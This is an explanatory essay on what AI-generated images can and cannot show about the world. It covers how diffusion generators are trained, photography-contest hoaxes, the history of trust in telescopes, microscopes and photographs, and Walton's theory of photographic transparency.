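# AI-generated images and knowledge: how synthetic pictures affect what people take to be real

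## What is an AI-generated image, and why does it raise questions about knowledge?

An AI-generated image is a picture that a trained computer model computes, usually from a short written description (the prompt), with no camera recording the scene. Some generated images look like cartoons or posters, but others look like photographs, and these raise questions about knowledge. A photograph ordinarily counts as a trace of what it shows. The face or street in it helped to cause the picture, so a viewer can learn about that face or street by looking. A generated picture can look the same without having that cause. Generated images therefore raise two epistemic questions, meaning questions about knowledge, evidence and the reasons for belief. The first is what a viewer can learn from them, and the second is how their spread affects the value of real photographs as evidence.

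OpenAI reported in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) that its image tools produce more than 3 billion pictures a week. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the generators available on 1 October 2026, including OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5, Google's Nano Banana models, xAI's Grok Imagine Image 2.0, Alibaba's Qwen-Image 3.0 Pro, ByteDance's Seedream 5.0, Midjourney V8.2 and FLUX 3. Most people use these through a company's servers, where the company can refuse a request. Alibaba also lets anyone download Qwen-Image 2.1 and run it on their own hardware, where the company cannot refuse requests. In its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a report on the model's risks and safeguards, OpenAI wrote that the model's new realism could, without safeguards, allow "more convincing deepfakes". A deepfake is a generated or altered picture, video or sound recording that shows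 a person doing or saying something they did not.

### How an image generator works

Most current generators rely on diffusion, a method that starts from random noise and removes it little by little until a picture remains. The largest companies publish few details about their generators. OpenAI's system card, for instance, gives the broad sources of its training data but not the design of the model. *Lens* (2026), by Microsoft's Lens team, describes in close detail how the team built a smaller system.

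Training an image generator begins with captioned pictures. The team gathered about 800 million from public collections, private collections and some synthetic material, after filtering out those that were blurry, badly exposed, watermarked or rated unattractive by a scoring program. GPT-4.1, a language model that can read images, then wrote a caption for each picture, averaging about 109 words and covering the objects, their positions and the background. To test whether detailed captions helped, the team trained three small models that differed only in whether their captions were brief, detailed or half of each. The model with detailed captions did best on a benchmark that checks whether a picture contains the objects, numbers and colours in the prompt.

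Training then teaches the network to undo damage. MIT's *Generative Models of Images* compares the damage to a gas spreading out: every pixel wanders at random until the picture dissolves, and the model learns to run the film backwards. In the version that the Lens team used, a separate program first compresses each picture into a smaller array of numbers, *x*. The training program draws an array of random numbers of the same size, *ε*, picks a noise level *t* between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

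$$x_t = (1-t)\,x + t\,\varepsilon$$

At *t* = 0 the mixture is the clean picture, and at *t* = 1 it is pure noise. The network receives the mixture, the noise level and the caption, and estimates *ε* − *x*, the direction from the picture to the noise. The program adjusts the network over hundreds of thousands of rounds to reduce the squared error of this estimate. When the noise is heavy, many pictures would fit the mixture, and the estimate with the smallest expected error is an average over all of them. So the network learns what pictures with a given caption tend to look like.

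To make a new picture, the program starts from static with no picture underneath. The network estimates the direction of the noise, the program takes a small step the opposite way, and the cycle repeats. Lens takes 20 steps, or about three seconds on one high-end chip, and a decoder then turns the compressed result back into pixels. The prompt steers every step. The network makes one estimate with the prompt, *v*(prompt), and one without it, *v*(none), and the program exaggerates the difference, in Lens by a factor of five:

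$$v = v(\text{none}) + 5\,[\,v(\text{prompt}) - v(\text{none})\,]$$

Before the image is generated, a language model rewrites the user's request into a longer, more detailed prompt. Someone who types "a wet street" may get a café and a pedestrian that the language model added. The random starting noise determines the details that the final prompt leaves out, so the same prompt with new noise produces a different street.

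After the main training, the Lens team had another model score the pictures against checklists, each of which required the picture to be "structurally coherent and physically plausible". The scores then guided further training. A picture of a street that never existed can fully meet that requirement, and no stage of the process compares the output with an actual place.

Some generators work differently. OpenAI (2025) described the image generator in its GPT-4o model as autoregressive, meaning that it builds a picture piece by piece, with each piece depending on those before it, much as a language model produces text. This makes little difference to a viewer, since the picture still comes from a prompt and from patterns in existing pictures.

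### One street, four pictures

Suppose a woman with a red umbrella is crossing at a real street corner in the rain, and a white van stands at the kerb with its number plate facing the viewer.

Somebody photographs a woman crossing the street with a red umbrella. Light from the umbrella reaches the sensor and leaves a red patch in the picture. If the umbrella had been green, the patch would have been green. This is called counterfactual dependence, which means that the picture would have looked different if the thing shown had looked different. The photographer still chose where to stand, may have hired the woman to cross, and may later post the picture under the name of the wrong city. Those choices can mislead people badly, but the colour of the patch still depends on the colour of the umbrella.

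If an editor then removes the van by hand and paints paving in its place, most of the picture still depends on the scene, but the painted patch depends on what the editor thought a kerb should look like. A viewer who knows where the patch is can still use the rest.

The third picture is an enhanced image, a camera recording to which a trained model has added or sharpened detail. Suppose the original was small and showed a number plate as a grey smudge, which the model turned into crisp, readable characters. The smudge came from the scene, but the added detail came from the model's training on other pictures. Many different plates would have left the same smudge, and the model could produce the same characters for all of them. The recording cannot be cleanly separated from the model's guess, because both are in the same pixels. Phone cameras may already do some of this. *Crafting Synthetic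 Realities* (2024) contrasts them, because they enhance a real photograph, with generators that make the whole picture.

The fourth picture comes from a prompt describing a woman with a red umbrella crossing a wet street, with a white van at the kerb. The network learned what streets look like from many training pictures, but this particular corner contributed nothing. If the woman had carried a green umbrella that morning, the generated picture would have been the same, because it depends on the prompt, the noise and the trained network.

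A viewer cannot tell which of the four a picture is from the name of the software. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (Qwen team, Alibaba, 2026) describes a single model that both generates and edits pictures, and OpenAI advertises that Images 2.5 can change only the part a user asks about. Someone can therefore upload the real photograph of the street and ask for a crash that never happened. Web search blurs the fourth case further. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), that model could already draw on live search results while making a picture. Wu and colleagues warn that a generator can place a real street sign inside an incident that never happened. It is therefore better to ask which parts of a picture would have come out differently if the street had been different.

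### Good pictures and true ones

Whether a picture is beautiful, original or a work of art is an aesthetic question, while what a viewer may conclude from it about the world is an epistemic one. One picture can matter in both ways. Patrick Pan's *"Deepfakes" and the End of the Photographic Age* gives the example of a portrait of a former pet, which its owner may keep both as a reminder of how the animal looked and because it is a fine picture. Pan argues that generated images can express an artist's intentions, because people choose the training pictures, influence the output and select among the results, but that these images carry no information about any actual object in the way a photograph does. The essay deals with an older kind of generator, but its argument also applies to newer ones.

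In December 2022 the Berlin artist Boris Eldagsen entered *The Electrician*, a black-and-white picture of two women with the haze and light streaks of an old print, in the Creative category of the Sony World Photography Awards. The rules allowed "any device". Neither woman had posed, because the picture came from an image generator, DALL-E 2 (Seymour, 2023, *The camera never lies?*). Eldagsen's *Sony World Photography Awards 2023* (2023) lists repeated rounds of prompting, inpainting (having the model redraw a chosen part) and outpainting (having it continue the picture past its edges). Sony's winners' announcement, *Open Competition 2023 Category Winners & Shortlist Announced* (2023), praised "a haunting black-and-white portrait", one of over 200,000 entries in the Open competition. On 13 April 2023 Eldagsen went on stage in London and refused the prize, saying that "AI is not photography".

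The two sides still disagree about who knew what. Australian Photography's *Artist refuses prize for AI creation at Sony World Photo Awards* reports that the organisers told The Guardian they had known about the AI and that the category welcomed experimental methods. They also accused Eldagsen of a "deliberate attempt at misleading us". Eldagsen replies that he had explained everything to one of their staff, and that their press officer then wrote to ask how he had made the picture. By his own chronology, though, he first told them about the AI on 3 March, the day after they told him he had won. When the picture was chosen, the people choosing it had the image, a title that means "fake memory", and anything they looked up themselves.

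In 2024 the writer and photographer Miles Astray deliberately did the reverse, entering a real photograph in the AI category of the 1839 Awards, as he told CBS News for *A real photo took two honors in an AI competition*. The photograph, taken on Aruba with an ordinary Nikon according to Digital Camera World's *Reverse robot ruse*, shows a flamingo scratching its belly with its neck folded so far under that the bird appears headless. Astray (2024), in *I won an AI image award with a real photo*, recounts that it won the public vote and an award from a jury that included people from the New York Times, Getty Images and Christie's. He then told the organisers that the photograph was real, and they disqualified it out of fairness to the other entrants.

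*The Electrician* and the flamingo picture both did very well on the aesthetic test. But a visitor to the exhibition who took *The Electrician* for a photograph, and concluded that two women had once stood like that in front of a lens, would have been wrong. Anyone who concluded from the flamingo picture that such a bird had stood on such a beach would have been right, but the jurors had no reason to conclude this because they believed a generator had made it. Nothing visible in either picture revealed its origin, yet learning the origin changed what a viewer was entitled to believe. It also changed who could keep a prize, so origin matters in aesthetic contests too, if only for fair competition.

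Astray's win in one contest is weak evidence for his claim that nature still outdoes the machine. He is more convincing when he says the jurors missed the real photograph because they did not expect one in an AI category. In both his case and the Sony case, the jury seems to have inferred a picture's origin from the category it was entered in. The two stunts are therefore poor measures of how well people can tell AI-generated images from photographs by eye, but they do show how much the setting affects judgment. Eldagsen and Astray (2026) later discussed both cases with the photographer Joan Fontcuberta, who would call such pictures "algorithmic photography". Eldagsen said there that "the image is no longer proof" and that the process behind it now is.

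### What a viewer may conclude

Suppose the photograph of the woman with the umbrella appears online with the caption "Market Street, this morning". Someone on the corner who saw her cross the street has perceptual knowledge, which comes from seeing or hearing something oneself. Someone who heard about it from a neighbour has testimony, and relies on the neighbour's honesty and competence. Evidence is a broader category that includes anything that makes a claim more likely to be true, as wet paving is evidence of rain. The photograph is evidence that she crossed, and photographs have always had authority because they seem closer to seeing an event than to being told about it.

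If the picture under the same caption is AI-generated instead, a viewer who believes the caption is relying entirely on the testimony of the person who posted it, even though looking at the picture seems like seeing the event. The picture makes the claim vivid and perhaps persuasive, but it adds no support, because the person could have produced it just as easily if nobody had crossed.

That reasoning is about whether a particular event happened at a particular place and time. A generated picture is a better source for general facts about what kinds of things look like. A model trained on hundreds of millions of pictures has picked up a lot about umbrellas and vans, and a child who had never seen a flamingo could learn from a generated one that flamingos are pink. In Pan's example of generated portraits, the faces vary in age, gender and skin tone, as real faces do, but a viewer can't learn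 anything from them about any actual person.

Even general lessons drawn from generated images can be unreliable. The Lens team discarded ugly, dim and blurry pictures before training, so a person who learned about streets from such a model would probably think they look better than they do. Some of the training material was also synthetic. And a viewer cannot tell from one generated picture which details reflect a pattern across thousands of photographs and which came only from the starting noise. For example, a generated picture of a rare bird may get the beak right and the feet wrong, and nothing in the picture would show which is which.

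Viewers could learn both a particular fact and a general one from Astray's photograph. One flamingo on Aruba stood with its head hidden, and flamingos can fold themselves until the head is out of sight. A juror who thought the picture was AI-generated would more likely have taken the missing head for a mistake by the image generator.

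## How did photographs and scientific instruments come to be trusted?

The jurors who misjudged Eldagsen's and Astray's pictures relied on the contest category to judge where the pictures came from. Similarly, anyone who uses a photograph as evidence relies on cameras, photographers and editors to work as they should. More than two centuries before photography, people had to decide whether to trust scientific instruments in the same way. An eyepiece shows a pattern of light, and somebody has to work out whether the pattern comes from the object or the instrument.

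### Galileo's moons

In January 1610 Galileo Galilei saw four small bodies near Jupiter through his telescope and concluded that they were moons. He announced them that March in *Sidereus nuncius* (The Starry Messenger). According to History Today's *Galileo's Telescopes*, he invited philosophers and mathematicians in Venice, Padua, Florence, Pisa and Bologna to look for themselves. Cremonini, the highest-paid academic in Italy and a good friend of Galileo's, refused. Others looked and said they could not see what he described.

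People who doubted Galileo's *Sidereus Nuncius* (1610) had some excuse, because they had little means of checking it. Glass-makers in several Italian cities were already selling weak telescopes, but Galileo warned that anyone with less than about 20-fold magnification would not see some of what he described. He did not explain how to grind strong enough lenses, or mention that he sharpened the view by covering the outer part of the front lens, where the glass was most irregular. Biagioli argues in *Replication or Monopoly?* that Galileo withheld these details on purpose. He had gone from a three-power telescope to a nine-power one in a few weeks and to a twenty-power one in about four months, and he feared that others would progress as fast and make the next discoveries before him. So he sent telescopes to princes and cardinals, who would not compete with him. He sent none to the astronomer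 Johannes Kepler in Prague, who pleaded for one and had already endorsed the discovery of Jupiter's moons in print without having seen them.

Of the five confirmations that Biagioli dates to 1610, only Kepler's involved a telescope that Galileo had made.

| Who saw the moons | When in 1610 | With which telescope |
|---|---|---|
| Antonio Santini, a Venetian merchant with no particular background in astronomy or optics | May | One he built |
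| Johannes Kepler, Prague | Late August and early September | One that Galileo had sent to the Elector of Cologne |
| Thomas Harriot, England | October | Not one of Galileo's |
| Peiresc and Gaultier, France | November | Not one of Galileo's |
| Jesuit mathematicians of the Collegio Romano, Rome | From 22 November | Some from Santini, some they made themselves |

Biagioli dates the end of the argument over Jupiter's moons to 17 December, when Christoph Clavius, the senior Jesuit mathematician in Rome, wrote to Galileo to confirm them. That was nine months after Galileo's book appeared, and for about two of those months Jupiter was too close to the Sun to observe. It mattered a great deal that observers used separate telescopes, because a flaw in Galileo's glass could not have put four lights beside Jupiter in an instrument that Santini built in Venice.

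The Jesuit mathematicians were slow to judge Galileo's discoveries. Even after their first sightings, Clavius wrote to Santini that they were not sure whether the lights were planets. *I Am Now the Starry Messenger*, a study of their reaction, dates their comment on the discoveries to more than a year after Galileo's book. It suggests that the telescope had not yet proved trustworthy and that strict rules held the mathematicians back. Clavius also long resisted the claim that the Moon's surface is uneven, according to Edward Worth Library's *Galileo and the Telescope*. Galileo inferred the unevenness from the jagged line between the Moon's light and dark parts, so the dispute was as much about what that line meant as about whether the telescope showed it.

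The confirmations were also limited because everybody used much the same device, a pair of lenses in a tube. Agreement among such telescopes rules out a fault in one of them, but it would not have revealed a fault they all shared. This was a serious problem for microscope users.

### Why the microscope took longer

Microscopes were toys in rich households long before most biologists would rely on them. Hacking's 1983 chapter *Microscopes* explains why. Lenses polished in the usual way have a spherical surface, which focuses light from the edge and the middle at different points, so a dot on the specimen becomes a smear. Red and blue light also focus at different points, which lays a sharp red image over a blue blur. Xavier Bichat, whom many regard as the founder of the study of tissues, would not allow a microscope in his laboratory in 1800. When people observe in obscurity, he wrote, "each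 sees in his own way and according as he is affected". As late as the 1860s, microscopists seriously disputed whether the globules they saw, which were in fact products of the instrument, were part of living matter.

Hacking thinks the ban was sensible at the time. Lenses later improved, and from the 1860s new aniline dyes made transparent tissue visible. But most of these dyes are strong poisons, so the viewer usually sees a dead cell, which may be damaged and contain structures created by the staining. In 1873 the physicist Ernst Abbe showed that a microscope builds its image by recombining light that passes straight through the specimen with light that diffracts, or spreads out, as it passes fine detail. People had supposed that the instrument simply enlarged a view. A president of the Royal Microscopical Society concluded that microscopic vision could not be compared with ordinary vision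 at all.

Hacking argues that microscopists come to trust what they see by using the microscope, and seldom by relying on optical theory. A biologist pushes a tiny glass needle through a cell wall under the lens, turns a screw, and watches fluid ooze out of the tip at that spot. Hacking's main argument, though, rests on a comparison between instruments. An electron microscope shows small dark dots, which biologists call dense bodies, in blood platelets. These might have been artefacts, meaning features that the instrument or the preparation produces and the specimen lacks. Hacking's teacher Richard Skaer expected to prove that they were. He fixed slices of platelet on a fine metal grid with a letter in each square, photographed them with the electron microscope, then stained the same slices and photographed them with a fluorescence microscope. The electron microscope depends on electrons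 passing through the specimen, while the fluorescence microscope depends on stained parts giving off light. The letters let Skaer find the same part of the same cell in both sets of pictures, and within five minutes he knew he had been wrong, because the dots were in the same places.

Hacking argues that it would be "a preposterous coincidence" if two processes with almost nothing in common produced the same false pattern. He offers the metal grid itself as another case. Its makers draw it large in pen and ink, shrink the drawing photographically, and deposit metal on the result. Under almost any kind of microscope, the tiny disc then shows the letters they drew. This is calibration, which means testing an instrument on something whose structure is already known. Hacking calls agreement between instruments an excellent but not conclusive reason for belief, and adds that ordinary eyesight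 doesn't provide conclusive reason either.

Bas van Fraassen disputes this. He defends constructive empiricism, the view that a successful theory gives us reason to believe what it says about things we can perceive without instruments, and leaves us free to suspend belief about the rest. Jupiter's moons count as observable because a traveller could go there and see them, but platelets are too small for anyone to see unaided. Kusch (2015), in *Microscopes and the Theory-Ladenness of Experience in Bas van Fraassen’s Recent Work*, summarises van Fraassen's 1985 reply to Hacking. Makers may have adjusted one microscope until it matched another, in which case their agreement is not independent evidence. Similar mechanisms acting on the same specimen would also give similar outputs whether or not the picture was faithful. And the grid argument is circular, because part of the evidence that the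 shrinking preserved the letters is that a microscope shows them.

Agreement between instruments is weaker evidence if one was adjusted to match the other, but this doesn't explain away Skaer's result. Even if someone had tuned the fluorescence microscope to match the electron microscope on other specimens, it is hard to see how that would have made the dots line up in a new one, especially when Skaer expected a mismatch. The objection that the two instruments agree because they work in similar ways is weaker still, since Hacking chose them because they work differently.

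Van Fraassen later changed his emphasis, and in *Constructive Empiricism Now* (2001) he proposes thinking of a microscope as an engine that creates new things to look at, whereas most people think of it as a window on a hidden world. He compares its images to rainbows. Everyone sees a rainbow and a camera records it, yet no coloured arch stands in the field, and two people in different spots see it in different places. He calls such things "public hallucinations". Some of them, like the reflection of a tree in water, are pictures of something real, and we know this because we can look at both the reflection and the tree and check how they line up. With a microscope, he says, we assume a similar relation between image and specimen but cannot check it.

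Feser (2026), in *Van Fraassen on microscopy*, objects that a person looking at books through eyeglasses sees the books, not an image in the glasses, and that a microscope is more like eyeglasses than like a pond. Van Fraassen's answer to this kind of objection is that people readily agree they are looking at an image when the same view is projected on a wall, so the experience of looking through the eyepiece cannot settle whether they are seeing an image or the object itself. Feser also argues that if a microscope image is like a reflection, there must be something that it reflects. This argument misses because, as Kusch explains, van Fraassen's diagram places the microscope image with reflections only in brackets, to leave open whether it is a copy of anything.

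Kusch thinks van Fraassen's replies to Hacking succeed but concedes that many if not most readers, Hacking included, remain unconvinced. Seager, who sets out to strengthen the reply, calls it "formally correct yet fundamentally unsatisfying", which seems fair. Van Fraassen aims only to show that agnosticism is a coherent option, and it is, but a biologist who adopted it would use the microscope just as before. Van Fraassen's remark about witnesses matters more for pictures in general. Two image generators trained on many of the same photographs may draw a kerb the same way, but their agreement would not be evidence about any real kerb.

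### Pictures without a hand in them

While microscopes were improving, many scientists had also begun to worry about the errors they introduced themselves. *The Image of Objectivity* (Daston and Galison, 1992) traces this worry through scientific atlases, the large illustrated volumes that taught anatomists, botanists and astronomers what a standard specimen looks like. Eighteenth-century atlas makers followed an ideal that Daston and Galison call truth to nature. Individual livers and flowers vary too much to serve as standards, so the atlas maker chose or composed a typical, ideal or average one, and took pride in the long experience that guided the choice. The picture might not match any liver that anyone had dissected, and readers relied on the atlas maker's judgment.

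In the second half of the nineteenth century, atlas makers came to see their own judgment as a temptation to alter pictures. The watchword was "Let nature speak for itself". In 1878 the French physiologist E. J. Marey looked forward to a science that would replace words with high-speed photographs and machine-traced curves. Daston and Galison call the new ideal mechanical objectivity, the aim of making pictures unaffected by the observer's hopes, theories and taste. They stress its moral tone. Scientists were to practise self-restraint and print the picture "warts and all", and where their discipline might fail, a machine would take over. Machines appealed to people who did not trust themselves to leave a picture alone, because machines did not tire and no theory influenced what they recorded.

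On this account, people trusted photographs because the camera seemed to keep human hands off the result, not because photographs were lifelike. Daston and Galison observe that many paintings looked more like their subjects than early photographs did, if only because painters had colour. Generated images complicate this ideal, because nobody draws them either. But Marey's machines were connected to the movements they recorded, and that connection made the absence of human intervention valuable.

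The ideal was also hard to live up to. An atlas has to show what is characteristic of a kind of thing, but an untouched photograph shows a single specimen, including its peculiarities. Daston and Galison describe how much scientists were willing to sacrifice to keep interpretation out, and how mechanical reproduction eventually disappointed them. Zone Books' description of their later book, *Objectivity*, mentions a further ideal, trained judgment, under which the atlas maker deliberately brings out patterns. Leaving images untouched was therefore only one of several policies in the sciences, and photographers outside the sciences had been retouching their pictures from the beginning.

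### Composite skies, spirits and staged massacres

Mia Fineman, a curator at the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, wrote a history of manipulated photography before Photoshop, which covers the 1840s to the 1990s (The Marginalian, *Faking It*, 2012). *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (Habgood-Coote, 2023) draws on her book to survey early fakery, much of which was not meant to deceive. Early negatives reacted so strongly to blue light that an exposure long enough to capture the land overexposed the sky. Many outdoor photographers therefore photographed the two separately and printed them together, and some used the same negative of clouds in several pictures. An essay on the history site Bunk notes that the sky might even come from a different place. A viewer could learn the line of the hills from such a print, but would have been misled about that day's weather, with no sign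 in the print that the sky had been added.

Portrait studios hired artists to colour prints and make clients look better. By the 1850s exhibitions included retouched photographs, sometimes beside the originals, though photographic societies in London and Paris tried to exclude retouched work. Other fakes were obvious jokes. Habgood-Coote doubts that anyone believed the postcard of a hunter in Iowa shooting rabbits the size of elephants.

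William Mumler used multiple exposures to make what he sold as photographs of spirits, and much of the public seems to have believed in them. He stood trial in New York in 1869, but the judge released him for lack of proof. On 4 May the *New York World* asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" It imagined a picture of the famous preacher Henry Ward Beecher in the arms of a woman, and worried about the effect of such pictures on private reputations and future historians. Articles about deepfakes raised similar concerns in 2018.

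Two years later the Paris portrait photographer Eugène Appert produced *Les Crimes de la Commune*, a series on the Paris Commune, the revolutionary government that ruled the city for some weeks in 1871. The pictures showed firing squads and imprisoned priests and women. After the Commune fell, Appert photographed the empty streets where he wanted to set the events. He posed actors separately, replaced their heads with those of real Communards, and pasted the figures into the streets. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* (2023) adds that some of the heads came from his own stock of portraits and others from pictures taken in prison, and that he finished by painting in smoke, blood and shadows. The captions gave names and dates, and one gave the time, half past four.

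The pictures sold widely as prints and postcards, but it is uncertain how many buyers thought they were real. According to the Cardiff essay, they convinced a large part of the French public. Habgood-Coote's article more cautiously says that people who knew nothing of photographic tricks would probably have taken them seriously. It also reports that a historian in the 1930s still believed they were real photographs, though of staged events.

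Appert needed streets, actors, photographs of heads and someone skilled with paint. These demands limited the number of people who could do such work, which gave viewers some reason to think that an ordinary photograph from an ordinary source was what it seemed. They had much less protection where somebody stood to gain from a fake. Mumler and Appert both had paying customers, and during the Spanish-American War of 1898 film-makers staged cavalry charges and filmed toy boats as naval battles. The difficulty of faking made fake holiday snaps unlikely, but it did not rule out fake pictures of atrocities, which viewers had more reason to worry about.

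### How press photographers made faking an offence

Newspapers altered photographs too. Until the 1880s, most photographs in illustrated papers were copies that artists made by hand and often embellished. Papers kept altering photographs after half-tone printing, which turns a photograph into a pattern of dots, let them print the photograph itself. Stephen Horgan wrote in *Photographic News* in 1884 that photographers very rarely caught a subject with enough "spirit" for exact reproduction, and that all photographs were altered in some way before they were printed. An editor of a photography magazine wrote in 1898 that "everybody fakes". In 1902 a speaker told the Photographers' Association of America that he believed in faking because it got past literal fact to a higher truth.

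In *'I believe in faking'*, the historian Andie Tucher (2017) finds that from about 1885 to 1910 the word "fake" had a milder sense in American journalism than it has now. It generally meant adding, inventing or correcting small details to make a story or picture more vivid and truer to life, and some practitioners at first welcomed it. Reporters changed their minds before photographers did. Many reporters added invented details to their stories in the 1880s, but by the late 1890s they were presenting themselves as a profession committed to facts, and "fake" had become an insult.

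Press photographers then followed the same course, as Habgood-Coote relates from Tucher's work. They pointed to the camera's faithful mechanical recording and their own public commitment to the truth, and they called rivals who altered pictures fakers. The appeal to mechanical recording came from the scientists' ideal, but it could not have been enough to earn trust, since the fakers used the same cameras. Trust also depended on the photographers' promise to be truthful and the threat of disgrace if they broke it. The members of what later became photojournalism defined it partly by excluding anyone who altered news pictures.

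Not every American newspaper followed the norm against faking news photographs. In the 1920s and 1930s the *New York Evening Graphic* illustrated current scandals with what it called composographs, which were collages of staged scenes, posed actors and stock faces. One from January 1927 shows the marital quarrels of "Peaches" and "Daddy" Browning. The paper often used the method for sexualised pictures of women, which earned it the nickname "the porno-graphic". The norm did not restrain governments either. Soviet retouchers removed Nikolai Yezhov, a disgraced head of Stalin's secret police, from a photograph of him beside Stalin at a canal. The state protected this kind of retouching and could also control the original, so no colleague could expose it.

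The respectable press, though, followed the norm against manipulating photographs well enough for the philosopher Dominic Lopes to base his account of photographic knowledge on it. Habgood-Coote quotes Lopes as saying that people still trust news and forensic photographs because "photo-manipulation is unprofessional, and is punished". Habgood-Coote combines this with the philosopher Sandy Goldberg's account of instruments. A person who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed, operate and maintain it, even though none of them has told the reader anything. A viewer of a news photograph relies in the same way on photographers and picture desks. When the *World* asked in 1869 who could trust a photograph, nobody yet vouched for photographs in general.

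Habgood-Coote uses this history to argue that present fears about deepfakes are exaggerated, and the record supports him insofar as it shows that fakery predates computers. But the remedy Tucher describes worked on people who had jobs and reputations to lose, in a trade small enough for members to know one another's work. It never applied to anonymous postcard sellers and does not apply to anonymous accounts online.

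### Film that suited pale skin

Rules against faking do not prevent errors built into the equipment. Until the 1980s, according to Habgood-Coote, manufacturers designed photographic film and its processing to render white skin accurately. Printers adjusted their colours against "Shirley" cards, which showed a pale-skinned woman and were named after the first model. When labs processed pictures of dark-skinned people by the prescribed method, the tones came out wrong and faces often disappeared into shadow.

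Each such photograph met the press's standards of honesty. Nobody had retouched it, the person had stood before the lens, and a different person would have left a different trace on the film. But the film lost differences between dark tones that a viewer on the spot would have seen, so it recorded a dark-skinned subject's face only coarsely. No photographer had to intend this, and the lab had followed its instructions and matched the colours to its reference card.

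The case shows that calibrating an instrument gives less reason to trust it on subjects unlike those used in the test. Hacking's metal grid is good evidence that a microscope renders letters of that size correctly, but weaker evidence about kinds of structure that nobody has tested. Similarly, a lab whose prints matched the Shirley card had good evidence about how it printed pale faces and very little about dark ones. Independent confirmation would not have helped much either, since two labs using the same film and the same card would have made the same mistake. The people best placed to notice it were those whose faces had come out wrong, and they did not set the standard.

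### Announcing the end of photography

In 1985 the magazine *Whole Earth Review* printed a doctored photograph of a UFO on its cover and announced that digital retouching meant "the end of photography as evidence of anything". Computers could now do in one sitting what Appert had done with scissors and paint, and they left no cut edges. By 2008, when the writer Fred Ritchin published *After Photography*, anyone with a home computer could alter a picture. Many functions of photo-editing software reproduce much older techniques, as Fineman points out, but the software let many more people use them.

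The prediction failed in its strong form, because newspapers and police laboratories kept using photographs as evidence even as they switched from film to digital files, which were easier to alter. Lopes, writing in 2016, found that "there has been no catastrophe" and credited the sanctions on manipulation, since the technology no longer made it difficult. This is a persuasive explanation of why trust survived, but it is weaker evidence that the trust was deserved. Sanctions apply only to fakes that are discovered, and the number of undetected fakes is unknown.

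In 2021 the Norwegian photographer Jonas Bendiksen, a member of the prestigious agency Magnum Photos, tested people's trust in documentary photographs. His *The Book of Veles* was about a town in North Macedonia that became known in 2016 for producing fake news. *Photorealism versus photography* (2024) recounts that the book looked like an ordinary documentary project. Bendiksen had photographed the landscapes and outdoor spaces, but the people and animals in them were computer graphics he had added, and an AI system had written the text. He expected a debate, but people praised the book as documentary work, and he did not immediately correct them.

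Bendiksen then sent the whole series, with a full-resolution copy of the book, to Visa pour l'Image, the photojournalism festival in Perpignan, France. The organisers offered him an evening screening. He felt conflicted but let it go ahead, because he thought only such a test would prove his point about the danger of such pictures passing for real ones. The festival screened his pictures as photojournalism.

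One festival cannot show how often fakes get through, and Bendiksen was unusually well placed to deceive it. But photojournalism had the strongest rules against faking of any part of photography, and specialists in the field had the files in front of them. They also had good reason to believe a Magnum photographer, because a member of the agency had more to lose from a fake than almost anyone. The threat of disgrace did not deter Bendiksen, because he planned to confess.

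## Can a generated image show anything real?

Anyone who saw Bendiksen's pictures at the Perpignan festival could have learned something true from the landscapes, which he had photographed, but nothing about who lives in Veles from the computer-generated people. Philosophers have argued for forty years about what the camera contributes to a picture. Their arguments now also apply to image generators, which are trained on photographs and might preserve some of that contribution in the images they produce.

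### What a photograph gives that a drawing does not

Shoppers on eBay study the photographs of items for flaws. The philosopher Catharine Abell uses this example because a hand-drawn picture would leave out any flaw the seller had missed or wanted to hide. Oliver Wendell Holmes made a similar point in an 1859 essay quoted by Magnus (2023) in *Generative AI and photographic transparency*. "In a picture you can find nothing which the artist has not seen", Holmes wrote, whereas a perfect photograph may contain beauties nobody has noticed yet.

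The philosopher Kendall Walton drew a much bolder conclusion. In *Transparent Pictures* (1984) he argued that photographs are transparent, which means that people see things through them, as they do through a telescope. He insisted that he meant this literally, and that people looking at old family photographs see their dead relatives. The core of his argument has four steps:

1. Part of what it is to see a thing is to have visual experiences that the thing causes mechanically, without anyone's beliefs coming in between.
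2. An object causes its photograph mechanically, and the photograph causes the viewer's experience mechanically.
3. An object causes a painting of itself only by way of what the painter believes about it.
4. So people see objects through photographs, and do not see them through paintings.

Paintings can still be accurate on this view. If a sitter had smiled instead of frowning, a careful painter would have painted the smile, so a good portrait depends counterfactually on the sitter. But this dependence works through the painter's beliefs. As Hopkins points out in *Factive Pictorial Experience* (2012), a courtroom artist who hallucinates an extra stenographer will draw her, while a photographer with the same hallucination gets a photograph without her. Walton later restated his view in roughly these terms, saying that if the objects in front of the camera had been different, the photograph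 would have been different too, even if the beliefs of the photographer and everyone else had stayed the same.

Walton needed a further condition, because some devices register things mechanically without letting anyone see them. He imagined a machine that detects light and prints a description of the scene in words. The description does not depend on anyone's beliefs, but someone reading it is not seeing the scene. He suggested that the difference lies in the mistakes people tend to make. Someone reading a description may confuse a house with a hearse because the words are alike, while someone looking at a house, or at a photograph of one, is more likely to confuse it with a barn.

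This condition also helps with an objection by Edwin Martin, which Walton discusses in *Looking Again through Photographs*. Martin argued that seismographs and footprints are as mechanical as photographs, yet nobody sees an earthquake through a seismogram. Someone reading a seismogram may mistake a passing lorry for a tremor, though the two look nothing alike. Footprints are harder for Walton to exclude, since people confuse the prints of shoes that look alike.

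Walton's account has two tests. A picture passes the dependence test if it would have differed had the thing it shows been different, with everyone's beliefs unchanged. It passes the confusion test if people's mistakes about the thing follow the way things look. Walton presents both as necessary for seeing, so critics can still propose further conditions that photographs fail.

Gregory Currie and Noël Carroll denied that people literally see things through photographs. Someone who sees a coffee cup sees it in front of them, but someone who looks at a photograph of Lincoln cannot place Lincoln anywhere in relation to their own body. Carroll held that people do not literally see a thing unless they know roughly where it is in the space they inhabit. Walton replied in 1997 with the example of a viewer who sees a carnation by way of a long series of mirrors. The viewer does not know how many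 mirrors there are or how they are angled, and so cannot tell where the flower is. Yet everyone in the debate agreed that people see things in mirrors. Currie was prepared to deny that this viewer sees the carnation, which is hard to accept.

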